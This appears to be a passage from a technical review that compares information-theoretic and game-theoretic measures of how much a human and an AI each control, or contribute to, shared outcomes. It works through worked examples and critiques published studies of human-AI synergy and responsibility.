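Yang and colleagues argue that independent inputs have no redundancy, but this depends on the PID measure. For the same distribution, the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues gives 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas calculate 0.311 bits of synergy, using a measure based on what someone can learn without finding out either input. Knowing only whether the two decisions match reveals nothing about either decision alone, but it reduces uncertainty about the payment from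 0.811 bits to 0.5. The three approaches therefore give different values for the synergy even when the distribution is fixed.

The published work closest to a PID of a capacity also fixes the inputs. In *Defining Unique, Redundant, and Synergistic Quantum Information* (Ericson, Wang and van Enk, 2026), a sender encodes a message in one quantum bit by applying an operation to it, and two receivers hold other parts of the same quantum system. Ericson and colleagues divide the two receivers' joint capacity into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, which satisfy the same three equations as ordinary PID.

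This is possible because one encoding, in which the sender uses four operations with equal probability, is optimal both for the receivers together and for each receiver alone. A human-AI team has two senders and often no such common optimum. For example, when a payment requires approval from both, the human has the most influence if the AI always approves, but an AI that always approves has no influence of its own on the payment.

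### Decomposing actual behaviour

The remaining option is to use the distribution of actions that actually occurs. PID applies to it directly, without an optimum or an artificial reference. The decomposition is then correct for what the two parties did, but it does not measure what they could do. For example, if the AI approves every payment and the human approves 99 out of 100, the outcome carries 0.081 bits, all unique to the human. Yet the human could block any of those payments, and deciding by coin toss would raise the figure to a full bit.

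## Divisions from geometry and cooperative game theory

Many of PID's problems come from the redundant part, which the three PID equations leave undetermined. Perrone and Ay drop it and separate only what the interaction between the two actions adds. Later work by Ay, Polani and Virgo splits the remainder between the two parties. Both methods still need an input distribution. Cooperative game theory can avoid this by dividing the capacities themselves.

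### Distance from a channel without interaction

Perrone and Ay compare the real channel with *split channels*, which have the form

m(r|h,a) = φ₀(h,a) · φ₁(h,r) · φ₂(a,r).

The first factor only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because of the other two, each agent's action multiplies the odds between any two outcomes by an amount that doesn't depend on the other agent's action. For example, if pressing the human's button doubles the odds that a door opens, it does so whether or not the AI presses its button.

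The synergy is the distance from the real channel to the nearest split channel:

synergy = min over split m of Σ p(h,a) p(r|h,a) log₂ [p(r|h,a) / m(r|h,a)].

The rest of I(H,A;R) comes from the actions without interaction. Neither part is ever negative, but the method doesn't divide the non-interaction part between the human and the AI.

Parity is as far from a split channel as a one-bit outcome allows. Moving the human's switch from 0 to 1 turns the light on if the AI's switch is at 0 and off if it is at 1, so the human's action has no fixed effect on the odds that the light is on. If two fair coins set the switches, the nearest split channel is a light that does not depend on either switch, and the whole bit is synergy.

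The shared lever is a split channel. Apart from a constant, its Gaussian noise gives

p(r|h,a) ∝ exp(−(r − h − a)²/2) = exp(−(h + a)²/2) · exp(hr) · exp(ar − r²/2).

Perrone and Ay consider only finite sets of actions and outcomes, but this product has the required form, so the synergy is zero however the two parties choose their pushes. But the PID measure of Bertschinger and colleagues counts most of the lever's information as synergistic when the two parties are equally strong.

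More surprisingly, joint approval also has zero synergy. Suppose the odds of a payment going through are one to a billion with no signatures, and each signature multiplies them by a million. One signature gives odds of one to a thousand, and two give a thousand to one. This split channel behaves almost exactly like joint approval, and more extreme odds bring it as close as we like. Perrone and Ay count such limits as split channels, so joint approval is at distance zero from them. They nevertheless describe joint approval (AND) as having one bit of information, some of it synergistic. With fair coins as inputs, the total is 0.811 bits, and their definition gives no synergy.

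Perrone and Ay's synergy comes from the same minimisation over distributions Q as Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, except that Q must also preserve p(h,a). Perrone and Ay's synergy can therefore never be larger than Bertschinger and colleagues'. For joint approval with independent signatures, the added condition excludes the Q in which the two signatures always match.

Perrone and Ay argue that PID overestimates synergy without this condition, because it includes changes in how the actions are correlated. In their example, each action is −1 or 1 and pulls a two-valued outcome towards its own value. The channel is split by construction, but its PID synergy, calculated numerically, is positive. If the pulls are very strong, the channel becomes the totalistic channel. When the actions are independent fair coin flips, this channel transmits 0.5 bits, of which 0.311 are synergistic under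 PID and none under Perrone and Ay's measure.

We can't put their synergy into the PID equations to recover the other parts. For joint approval with fair coins, those equations make synergy 0.189 bits larger than redundancy, so zero synergy would mean a redundancy of −0.189 bits.

### Three parts instead of four

Ay, Polani and Virgo (2020), in *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory*, divide I(H,A;R) into a part for each source and a part for both together. They build up a model of the outcome by adding one relationship at a time:

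1. Start with a model in which the outcome is unrelated to the actions, which carries 0 bits.
2. Add the real relationship between the human's action and the outcome. The gain is I(H;R), which goes to the human.
3. Add the real relationship between the AI's action and the outcome. The gain is I(A;R|H) − T, which goes to the AI.
4. Replace the model with the real distribution. The remaining gain, T, goes to the two together.

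At each step, the model is the distribution of greatest entropy that matches the relationships added so far and the real p(h,a). The last gain is the *three-way interaction* that Shun-ichi Amari defined in 2001:

T = Ent(Q) − Ent(H,A,R),

where Q has the greatest entropy of all distributions with the real p(h,a), p(h,r) and p(a,r). In parity with fair coins, Q makes all eight combinations of switches and light equally likely, while only four occur in reality, so T = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. For two sources, T is the same as Perrone and Ay's synergy. Unlike interaction information, it is never negative.

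If the AI's relationship comes first, the AI gets I(A;R) and the human gets I(H;R|A) − T. Averaging the two orders gives

joint part = T,
human's part = ½ [I(H;R) + I(H;R|A) − T],
AI's part = ½ [I(A;R) + I(A;R|H) − T].

The human's part is thus the average of the human's unobserved and observed figures, less half of the joint part. Ay and colleagues proved that the division has the following properties for any number of sources:

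- No part is negative.
- The parts sum to the mutual information.
- Swapping the sources swaps their parts.
- If the outcome is a copy of the sources' actions, the joint parts are zero.
- If a system consists of two unrelated systems, its parts are the sums of theirs.

They left open whether the division satisfies a version of the target chain rule, one of the three conditions that no PID can meet all at once.

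The table shows the formulas' results for the five test cases, using the same input distributions as the PID table. The results for separate switches, parity and joint approval match the published values.

| Case | Human | AI | Joint | PID synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate switches | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint approval | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Menu with a veto | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0 | 0 |
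| Shared lever | 0.27 | 1.77 | 0 | 0.5 |

The human now gets 0.27 bits on the lever, where PID gave them no unique information. This is an improvement, since the human's push does move the lever.

When two sources always have the same value and the outcome copies it, the published result is half a bit for each source and zero for the joint part. This case applies to the lamp when only the AI's switch controls it and the human copies the AI. The human gets half the credit for a lamp they cannot affect, so the division fails the requirement that a party without influence gets nothing. It meets the requirement when the actions are independent, because both of the human's figures are then zero. Ay, Polani and Virgo presented the sources as causes of the target in their 2019 preprint, but in the published version they warn against reading causation into the word "inputs".

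The method handles the three-source example that no PID could decompose consistently. In that example, the outcome shows the actions of a human and two agents, and any two actions determine the third. Each party gets two thirds of a bit, and the shares sum to the correct total of 2 bits. But without the second agent, the human would get a full bit, even though the outcome shows the human's action equally clearly in both cases.

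The division also depends on the input distribution. In joint approval, the joint part is zero for every distribution that reaches the 1-bit capacity, because the channel is a limit of split channels. But the human's part is 1 bit if the AI always approves, 0 if the human always approves, and half a bit if one coin decides for both. In parity, the joint part itself varies. If the human tosses a fair coin, the joint part falls from 1 bit to 0 as the AI's choice becomes predictable, as the synergy does in PID.

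### What counts as needing both parties

Parity needs both parties under both PID and the three-part division, but the two methods give different results for joint approval and the lever. For a payment that requires two signatures, the three-way interaction is zero, which seems wrong because neither party can release the payment alone. It is zero because the relationships between pairs of variables are enough to reconstruct the whole distribution. No payment goes through without the human's signature, and none goes through without the AI's, so every payment must have both. An observer can therefore infer the rule from pairwise data, but this doesn't mean that either party could release a payment without the other.

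For the lever, zero is the better answer, because neither push changes the effect of the other.

But the three-way interaction depends on the shape of the noise as well as on whether the actions add up. The lever is a split channel only because its noise is Gaussian. For any other smooth noise whose density is never zero, the log density isn't quadratic, so p(r|h,a) can't be written as the required product. Some of the information can then become joint, even though the pushes still add up. A measure of what requires cooperation should not depend on the shape of the noise.

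So neither measure consistently identifies what only joint action achieves. Both describe how actions and outcomes are related under one pattern of behaviour, but the question about the payment is what each party could do without the other, which capacities address more directly.

### A game with capacities

A cooperative game assigns a number, called its *worth*, to every group of players. For one human and one AI, we can set

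v(H) = the human's capacity when the AI is absent,
v(A) = the AI's capacity when the human is absent,
v(HA) = the joint capacity.

Each coalition's worth is already a maximum over input distributions, so this approach avoids the choice between optimal distributions that kept the PID of a capacity from being unique.

The *joint surplus* is what the team has beyond the two separate worths:

surplus = v(HA) − v(H) − v(A).

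Game theorists call this the pair's Harsanyi dividend. The human's *Shapley share* averages what the human adds when joining first, v(H), and when joining second, v(HA) − v(A):

human's Shapley share = ½ [v(H) + v(HA) − v(A)].

This equals v(H) plus half the surplus. The AI gets v(A) plus the other half, so the shares sum to the joint capacity. The shares are never negative as long as adding a party doesn't reduce the capacity, and a human without influence gets zero.

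The worths depend on what an absent party does, as the separate capacities did earlier. The table uses a menu of three options and a lever with P_H = 3 and P_A = 12, and gives all figures in bits.

| Case | What an absent party does | v(H) | v(A) | v(HA) | Surplus | Human's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate switches | Keeps its switch fixed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity | Keeps its switch fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
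| Parity | Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Joint approval | Approves | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Joint approval | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Menu with a veto | AI proposes a fixed option, human accepts | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | −0.58 | 0.71 |
| Menu with a veto | AI proposes a fixed option, human blocks | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Shared lever | Doesn't push | 1 | 1.85 | 2.40 | −0.45 | 0.78 |
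| Shared lever | Pushes at random with full power | 0.15 | 1 | 2.40 | 1.25 | 0.78 |

In joint approval, the surplus depends on what is assumed about an absent party. If an absent party counts as approving, the surplus is −1, because the other party decides every payment alone and the same bit is counted in both separate worths. If an absent party counts as refusing, the surplus is 1, because neither party can do anything alone. The surplus therefore can't serve as a fixed amount of joint control, and it fails the requirement that no part is negative.

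The surplus has the same form as interaction information and shares its weakness: it can be zero even when some of the team's control requires both parties. Suppose a team handles two unrelated payments, and an absent party's silence counts as approval for the first but as refusal for the second. Adding the two joint-approval rows gives worths of 1, 1 and 2, the same as for separate switches. The surplus is therefore zero, although the second payment needs both signatures.

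The Shapley shares in joint approval stay at half a bit each under both assumptions, because the formula depends only on the total and the difference v(H) − v(A). Any change of assumption that moves both worths by the same amount therefore changes the surplus but not the shares. In the lever example, replacing silence with random pushes lowers both worths by 0.85 bits, so the human's share stays at 0.78 bits.

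This stability disappears if the two parties have different defaults. Suppose a payment system treats silence from the AI as approval but requires a signature from the human. Then v(H) = 1, v(A) = 0 and v(HA) = 1. The human's Shapley share is the whole bit and the AI's is zero, even though the AI can block any payment the human signs. Reversing the defaults gives the whole bit to the AI. In the menu example, the human's share also depends on the default, rising from 0.71 to 1.5 bits when an absent human counts as blocking instead of accepting. Giving both parties the same default works for joint approval, but in the menu example the human and the AI have different kinds of action, so it isn't clear what "the same" would mean.

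### The argument from fairness

The usual argument for Shapley shares is that only they satisfy the three axioms that Madiman lists together with the rule that a party that adds nothing gets nothing. For two parties, the proof is short. Any set of worths in which v(HA) is at least as large as v(H) and v(A) is a sum of three pieces:

1. *Either party suffices.* This piece has the size of the smaller separate worth. The parties are interchangeable in it, so each gets half.
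2. *Only the stronger party matters.* This piece is the difference between v(H) and v(A). The other party adds nothing to it, so the stronger party gets all of it.
3. *Both are needed.* This piece is v(HA) minus the larger separate worth. The parties are again interchangeable, so each gets half.

For the lever, with silence as the baseline, the pieces are 1, 0.85 and 0.55 bits. The human gets half of the first, none of the second and half of the third, for a total of 0.78 bits.

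The axiom about adding games is reasonable here, because if a team works on two unrelated tasks side by side, the capacities add, and so can the shares. Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, report that the games behind the three-part division don't form a linear space, so sums and multiples of them need not correspond to any probability distribution. In the capacity game, by contrast, each of the three pieces is the game of a possible channel, such as a lamp or a payment with the right amount of noise.

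Equal weighting of the two orders comes entirely from the axiom that renaming the parties changes nothing. Kroupa and colleagues show that, in the games they study, any other weighting also gives non-negative shares that satisfy the remaining axioms. The same holds for the capacity game. If the order in which the human comes first has weight w, the human gets

w · v(H) + (1 − w) · [v(HA) − v(A)].

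For joint approval, this can be any amount from 0 to 1 bit, even after we have chosen a baseline.

Madiman recommends the Shapley value for dividing the capacity of a Gaussian channel when its senders have no natural order. A person who adopts an AI tool naturally comes first, because they could act before the tool arrived. Giving the human v(H) and the AI the rest would describe what the tool added. It would also give the AI all the credit for anything that needs both of them, which is hard to defend if the human's cooperation is equally necessary. The Shapley value's equal weighting favours neither side, but this neutrality is a choice about how to assign credit and doesn't follow from the channel itself.

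Other fairness axioms can lead to other shares. *The Gaussian Multiple Access Wiretap Channel with Selfish Transmitters* (2024) uses axioms about changing a transmitter's power limit and its channel to an eavesdropper, and proves that exactly one allocation satisfies them. A simple axiom of this general kind would require the weaker party's share to stay the same if the stronger party reduces its power to match. Reducing the AI's power on the lever from 12 to 3 leaves a joint capacity of 1.85 bits, of which each party would get half. The human would then get 0.93 of the original 2.40 bits instead of 0.78. This axiom seems no less fair than the one about adding games.

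Researchers in communications have also criticised the Shapley value because it can give senders a reason to leave. La and Anantharam (2003), in *A Game-theoretic Look at the Gaussian Multiaccess Channel*, studied users who threaten to jam a shared channel unless they get more of its capacity. An allocation is in the *core* of such a game if no group could do better on its own. The tutorial *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) notes that the Shapley value can fall outside the core, which would make cooperation unstable.

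With two parties, this can't happen when the surplus is zero or positive, because each gets at least its separate worth. When the surplus is negative, no allocation is in the core, since the separate worths add up to more than the total. But the objection matters less for influence than for data rates, because a user can demand a faster connection, while a human and an AI don't negotiate over who receives the bits in a Shapley calculation.

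A more serious objection is that the shares measure credit rather than control. The human with a menu has two buttons and can therefore convey at most 1 bit per choice, but their Shapley share is 1.5 bits if an absent human counts as blocking. The extra half bit is credit for making the AI's proposals effective, and the human can't use it to select among them. In some cases, the shares do have a practical meaning. If the two parties push the lever independently, the lever's total is 2 bits and the human's Shapley share is 0.57 bits, the midpoint of a range of rates from 0.15 to 1 bit. The human can send messages at this rate if the receiver alternates equally between the two decoding orders. But the parties could not send independent messages at rates equal to their shares of the full 2.40 bits, because those shares add up to more than the 2 bits that independent action allows.

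Shapley shares also don't measure how much influence a person has with the AI they actually work with. In joint approval, the human has 0 bits of influence with an AI that always refuses and 1 bit with an AI that always approves, but the human's Shapley share is half a bit in both cases.

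## Measuring the parts in real human-AI interaction

To measure how much influence a person has with the AI they actually work with, we need data on their interaction, usually a log of what the human did, what the AI did and what happened. A long enough log gives a good estimate of p(h,a,r), which is the only input to PID. But a team in which the human decides and a team in which the AI decides can produce the same log.

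### One log, four arrangements

Suppose a log of many evenings shows that the human's action, the AI's action and a lamp's state always match, and that the lamp is on half the time. Any PID without negative parts then assigns 1 bit to redundancy and zero to the unique and synergistic parts. At least four causal arrangements could produce this log, and experiments can distinguish them.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, defined a measure for such experiments. Their *information flow* keeps the observed frequency of each action but replaces the observed link between action and outcome with the result of setting the action:

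flow from H to R = Σ p(h) p(r|do(h)) log₂ [p(r|do(h)) / Σ p(h′) p(r|do(h′))].

The first sum runs over h and r, and the second over h′. The notation do(h) means that an experimenter sets the human's action to h, whatever the human would have chosen. The table gives the flows in bits for the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Human to lamp | AI to lamp | Human to AI | AI to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
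| Human gives a command, AI operates the lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI gives advice, human operates the lamp | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Human operates the lamp, AI copies on a disconnected switch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI operates the lamp, human copies on a disconnected switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An experimenter can separate the last two rows with one experiment, by setting the human's switch and checking whether the lamp follows. This doesn't separate the first two rows, because the lamp responds to both parties' actions in each. To separate those, the experimenter has to set one party's action and watch the other party. If the experimenter varies the human's command at random and the AI's action changes with it, the human decides. If the experimenter instead varies the AI's advice at random and the human follows it, the AI decides.

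But the party that decides now may not be the one with secure control. In the first row, the human's bit lasts only as long as the AI obeys, so the human's worst-case capacity is 0. In the second row, the human's worst-case capacity is 1 bit, because the human could start ignoring the AI's advice at any time. The flow from the AI to the lamp depends on the human's habit of following that advice.

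Information flow uses the actual frequencies of the actions, so a person who always gives the same command has a flow of zero. If we instead use the frequencies that maximize the flow from the human to the lamp, the result is the human's empowerment given how the AI currently responds.

When two parties never disagree, a log of their actions may not be enough to determine how much each one affects the outcome. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, two switches follow the same random signal, and the lamp always matches them. In one version, the lamp copies the first switch. In the other, the lamp would be on or off at random if the switches differed, as in the totalistic channel. Both versions produce the same log, but if an experimenter fixes the second switch, the information flow from the first switch to the lamp is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second.

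### Repeated exchanges

When an exchange goes on for many rounds, outcomes can influence later actions too. Suppose a lamp turns on and off at random, and each evening a person sets a disconnected switch to match the lamp's state from the evening before. After n evenings, the histories of the switch and the lamp share n − 1 bits of mutual information, but the person has no influence on the lamp.

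*Directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only what actions so far reveal about the current outcome beyond what earlier outcomes already reveal:

directed information from H to R = Σ_t I(H₁…H_t; R_t | R₁…R_{t−1}).

Empowerment is zero for the person whose switch is disconnected. Taking the maximum over all the ways a person could respond to earlier outcomes extends empowerment to repeated exchanges, provided the probabilities come from setting the actions.

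Directed information can also be calculated from a log with accurate timestamps, and it often identifies who leads. If the human gives a new random command each round and the AI copies it a moment later, the directed information is 1 bit per round from the human to the AI and zero in the other direction. But if both follow a random schedule that is missing from the log, and the AI acts first, the calculated value is 1 bit per round from the AI to the human, even though neither affects the other.

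Directed information can also miss real influence. Ay and Polani describe two parties who alternate between 0 and 1, always in opposite states. Each may be copying the other's last state, or each may be reversing its own. In both cases, a party's own past is enough to predict its next state, so the other party's past adds no information. *Transfer entropy*, a close relative of directed information, is therefore zero. For a single step, the information flow between the parties is 1 bit if they copy each other and 0 if each reverses its own state.

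A request to an AI system may also pass through several agents before it has any effect. *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) gives a definition of information flow for such chains. It tracks information about one specific message and guarantees an unbroken path from input to output.

### An interventional version of PID

*Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) applies a decomposition of mutual information to causal questions. Jansma (2025) objects that a quantity computed only from the joint distribution cannot give causal insight. His paper, *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, decomposes the effect of interventions instead.

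Jansma starts from the largest change in the average outcome that a party can cause:

M_H = max over h, h′ of (E[R|do(h)] − E[R|do(h′)]).

M_A is the same for the AI, and M_HA is the largest change when an experimenter sets both actions. Jansma defines the redundant part as the smaller of the two separate effects. For two parties, the rest follows:

Red = min{M_H, M_A},
U_H = M_H − Red,
U_A = M_A − Red,
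Syn = M_HA − max{M_H, M_A}.

No part can be negative. In joint approval, where a payment needs both signatures, suppose each party signs with probability p. The human's signature then raises the chance of payment from 0 to p, so the redundant part is p and the synergistic part is 1 − p. When p is close to 1, either party can nearly always decide the payment alone. If the outcome instead depends on the parity of two fair coin flips, one by each party, it is fully synergistic, as in ordinary partial information decomposition (PID).

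For the lamp with one disconnected switch, the whole effect is unique to whoever operates the lamp, which improves on the single redundant bit from the log. But when one party relays the other's decision, the effect is fully redundant in both directions, so the decomposition doesn't show who decides. Finding that out still requires an experiment that sets one party's action and observes how the other responds.

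These parts are changes in an average, so the outcome must be numerical and the parts are not measured in bits. Jansma notes that the same approach could work for other measures of causal power. If we use the capacities from the cooperative game, the formulas give the same three pieces as the derivation of the Shapley shares, now labelled redundant, unique and synergistic. These pieces are non-negative and sum to the joint capacity, and the decomposition doesn't require choosing between optimal distributions.

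However, it gives the wrong answer for separate switches. The worths are 1, 1 and 2, so the formulas give 1 redundant bit and 1 synergistic bit, even though each party controls its own lamp without needing the other. Minimum mutual information fails here in the same way. Jansma bases the definition of redundancy on that measure, but notes that critics have faulted it for its simplicity and suggests that other definitions could replace it.

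### The human's share of responsibility

The published measure most like a human share comes from research on automation. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted to know how much a human operator contributes to what a partly automated system does. Their main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. If A is the automation's classification and R is whether the system fires, the operator's responsibility is

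Resp = Ent(R|A) / Ent(R).

The human's responsibility is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's conclusion is known. Douer and Meyer assume that the system adds no noise of its own, so they attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the human. Suppose the automation reports targets half the time and the operator departs from each type of report in 5 per cent of cases. The operator's responsibility is then the binary entropy Ent(0.05), or 29 per cent. If the operator departs in only 1 per cent of cases, responsibility falls to 8 per cent.

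The operator could override every classification, so the operator has a full bit of empowerment in both cases. Douer and Meyer similarly distinguish authority from causal responsibility. Their analysis also gives the same result whether the operator must approve each engagement or can only stop it, because the formula depends on what the operator decides, not on which decision requires pressing a button. They conclude that human responsibility is often low even when the human has major functions, and that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can therefore mislead.

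In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. Douer and Meyer compared the responsibility the model predicts for an ideally rational person with the responsibility calculated from participants' actual choices and with participants' own ratings of their contribution. The predictions correlated strongly with both measures, except when participants were poor at the task and had a much better system. These participants relied on the system less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

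A high share isn't always desirable, because an operator who ignores the system and tosses a coin has a responsibility of 100 per cent.

The shares that the formula gives the human and the AI also need not add up to 100 per cent. If the two parties' actions together determine the outcome, the numerator equals I(H;R|A), which in PID terms is the human's unique information plus all of the synergy. Applying the same formula to the AI counts the synergy again. If each party acts on an independent fair coin flip, each gets a share of 100 per cent when the outcome is the parity of the two actions, and 62 per cent when the outcome requires both to approve.

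Finally, the formula uses observed frequencies, so it depends on the automation acting first. If the AI follows the human's commands perfectly, its action reveals the outcome, so the formula gives the human zero responsibility, just as it would if the human followed the AI's advice perfectly. Douer and Meyer's example avoids this problem because the automation classifies an object before the operator decides, but an AI agent that takes instructions acts after the human.

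### People solving problems with AI

The most detailed application of PID to people working with AI is in Riedl and Rosas's paper. It draws on an experiment analysed in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), in which 667 participants answered reasoning questions on subjects including physics and moral reasoning, with and without an AI system. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23.

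Riedl and Weidmann used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and found that the two were distinct. People with better *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others know and think, did better with AI but not alone. The people who did best alone also did best with AI, but weaker performers gained the most from it.

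Riedl and Rosas argue from these results that the information about the outcome, Y, must include synergy. They try to rule out the other three parts rather than calculate the synergy.

1. *Unique to the human.* Solo and collaborative ability are statistically distinct, and people improved on questions that neither they nor the AI could answer alone. The improvement can't simply be what the person already knew.
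2. *Unique to the AI.* This part can't exceed I(A;Y), which should be close to zero on questions the AI can't answer alone. People still improved on those questions, by 0.80 on the scale of the statistical model, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.01. People who gained more on questions the AI could answer also tended to gain more on those it couldn't, which is not what we'd expect if they were just copying its answers.
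3. *Redundant.* Under minimum mutual information, redundancy can't exceed I(H;Y), which approaches zero on questions too hard for the human. People changed a wrong solo answer to a right joint one on 17 to 19 per cent of the easiest questions and on 31 to 38 per cent of the hardest.

They conclude that the remainder is synergy. There is strong evidence that people and AI systems can together solve problems that neither can solve alone. The conclusion about PID is weaker because the argument uses A with more than one meaning.

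Suppose A records whether the AI can answer a question alone. On the questions the AI can't answer alone, A never varies, so it carries no information and the AI's unique part is zero. The unique part and the synergy add up to I(A;Y|H), which can't exceed the entropy of A. That entropy is zero on these questions, so the synergy is zero too.

If A stands for the messages the AI actually sent, it does vary, but then there is no reason for I(A;Y) to be zero. An AI that gets a physics problem wrong may still supply the right formula. People who receive the formula will succeed more often than people who don't, so the AI's message alone predicts success.

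Third, A could record whether the person had access to AI. Suppose nobody can answer a question alone, 35 per cent can with AI, and half the attempts are with AI. Access then carries 0.20 bits of information about success, all of it unique to the AI because every person's solo result is the same. Riedl and Rosas would count the same improvement as synergy.

They mention that Riedl and Weidmann also estimated a PID directly and found positive synergy. That estimate depends on the choice of variables but not on the argument by exclusion.

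Riedl and Rosas also argue from the finding that people with no theory of mind gained nothing from AI, as expected if the gain required both parties. Their estimated gain is −0.07, but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so the data are also compatible with a substantial gain. Riedl and Rosas note that the study measured theory of mind but did not manipulate it.

### Knowledge that the AI draws out

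Riedl and Rosas argue that even if the AI only reminded people of things they already know, this would be synergy by definition, because the knowledge doesn't appear in the person's solo answers and affects the outcome only when the AI triggers it.

Whether elicited knowledge counts as synergy depends on how often the AI elicits it. Let K be 1 if a person has the relevant knowledge but can't recall it alone, and let P be 1 if the AI gives a useful prompt. The person answers correctly only if both are 1, the same rule as joint approval. Suppose half of all people have the knowledge. If the AI always gives the prompt, K alone determines whether the answer is correct, so the full bit of information is unique to the human. If the AI gives the prompt at random half the time, Bertschinger and colleagues' measure gives 0.5 synergistic bits and 0.31 redundant bits.

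Riedl and Rosas avoid this by letting H stand for the person's solo responses, which don't reveal K. But then K is a third variable outside both sources. If everyone fails alone and the AI gives everyone the same prompt, H and A are both constant, so together they carry no information about who will succeed, and the relevant information is only in people's heads.

The human share depends heavily on this classification. If the AI always prompts the person, the same successes count entirely towards the human share when H includes what the person knows, but not at all when H includes only what the person can recall unaided.

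### A correct answer is not a controlled outcome

Even a sound argument for synergy here would not be about empowerment, because the outcome Y is whether an answer is correct. A person who submits the final answer to a question with four options has 2 bits of control over which answer is submitted, however good the AI's advice is. Better advice makes them more likely to submit the correct answer, but it doesn't give them more answers to choose from.

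A human and an AI can have synergistic information about an outcome without having any influence over it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a doctor and an AI each have evidence about whether a patient has a disease. The paper defines the value of evidence as the reduction in expected loss that its best use allows, which equals mutual information for one standard loss function. The two sources have synergy if their joint value exceeds the sum of their separate values. But neither the doctor nor the AI can influence whether the patient has the disease, because that was already determined before they gave an opinion.

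Their model also separates the value of the AI's evidence from how people use it. A doctor who treats the AI's recommendation as independent of evidence they both used will count that evidence twice. The doctor can then make worse decisions with the AI than without it, even though the pair has more information.

### Synergy as a measure of cooperation

Researchers at Honda's research institute in Germany proposed PID synergy as a measure of cooperation between people and machines. *Quantifying Cooperation Between Artificial Agents Using Information Theory* (Wollstadt and Krüger, 2022) defines cooperation as coordinated activity on interdependent subtasks in which the agents are committed to working together and make each other's actions more effective. Synergy is meant to capture this gain in effectiveness.

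The first test of the measure used simulated agents that collect food on a grid. The proportion of items too heavy for one agent ranged from none to all. Synergy between the two agents' actions, with the amount of food collected as the outcome, was higher for agents programmed to cooperate than for selfish or random ones. The gap was larger when more items required two agents, but it was significant even when none did. Positive synergy in this test therefore didn't mean that the task required both agents.

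Wollstadt, Krüger and Wiebel-Herboth (2023), in *Quantifying Cooperation Between Rule-Based Hanabi Agents Using Information Theory*, then studied Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. They simulated 1,000 games in each setting with five rule-based programs. The sources were one player's action (a hint, a discard or a card played) and the next player's action. The outcome was whether the second action led to an error, no point or a point.

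Programs that scored higher when playing with copies of themselves also had more synergy, with a correlation of 0.90, though this compares only five programs. When the best program played with the others, the correlation was 0.99. When a stronger program played with a weaker one, synergy was higher for the weaker program's results, which Wollstadt and colleagues interpret as one-sided cooperation towards the weaker player.

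These results all come from observed play, where both players' moves depend on the cards on the table. Those cards also affect whether the next move scores a point, so some of the synergy may reflect the state of the game. Replacing one player's hints with random ones would show how much of the synergy depends on the hints. The tests also had no human players, and Wollstadt and colleagues leave tests with humans to future work.

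### Two keys do not make a joint agent

Riedl and Rosas treat synergy as a test of emergence, the idea that a whole does something its parts don't. They first say that synergistic information is necessary for a system's behaviour to be emergent, but when they discuss human-AI teams, they treat positive synergy as sufficient. Concluding that a human and an AI with positive synergy form a single joint agent would go further than this.

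A vault that opens only if two people turn their keys at the same time follows the same rule as joint approval of a payment. Suppose the keyholders are strangers in separate rooms who each toss a coin to decide whether to turn the key. They have no common goal, and neither knows the other exists. Their actions still have 0.5 bits of synergy about the door, or 0.31 by the measure Riedl and Rosas use for the same rule. Jansma's interventional synergy, which is measured by experiment, is also positive, because the lock does require both keys.

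If the keyholders are instead colleagues who toss a coin each morning to decide whether to open the vault, and who always act together, they are much closer to a joint agent. But either person's action now reveals whether the door opens, so all the information is redundant and the synergy is zero. Positive synergy is neither sufficient nor necessary for joint agency.

Disturbing the team would give better evidence. If one key sticks, the colleagues will presumably wait or try again together, while the strangers will carry on tossing coins. One distribution p(h,a,r) doesn't show whether parties adjust to each other in pursuit of the same result, because that depends on how they behave across many situations. By Riedl and Rosas's own account, only the human adapted in the experiment with 667 participants, which fits a person who is good at using a tool at least as well as it fits a joint agent.

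### Sample size and bias

Small samples produce apparent synergy where none exists. Suppose a human and an AI each choose at random among four actions, and the outcome is one of four states that neither affects, so every true value is zero. After 200 rounds, the standard approximation for the bias gives an average estimate of 0.16 bits for I(H,A;R) and 0.03 bits for each party alone. The estimated synergy therefore averages at least 0.10 bits. The bias is largest for the joint term because it involves 16 combinations of actions, compared with four actions for each party alone.

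Riedl and Rosas recommend correcting for this bias and comparing the result with shuffled data, in which any remaining synergy must be an artefact. They also advise checking the calculation on simple cases with known answers, such as parity and joint approval, and reporting a second PID measure. Errors matter more for synergy than for total information because synergy is calculated by subtracting several estimates from one another.

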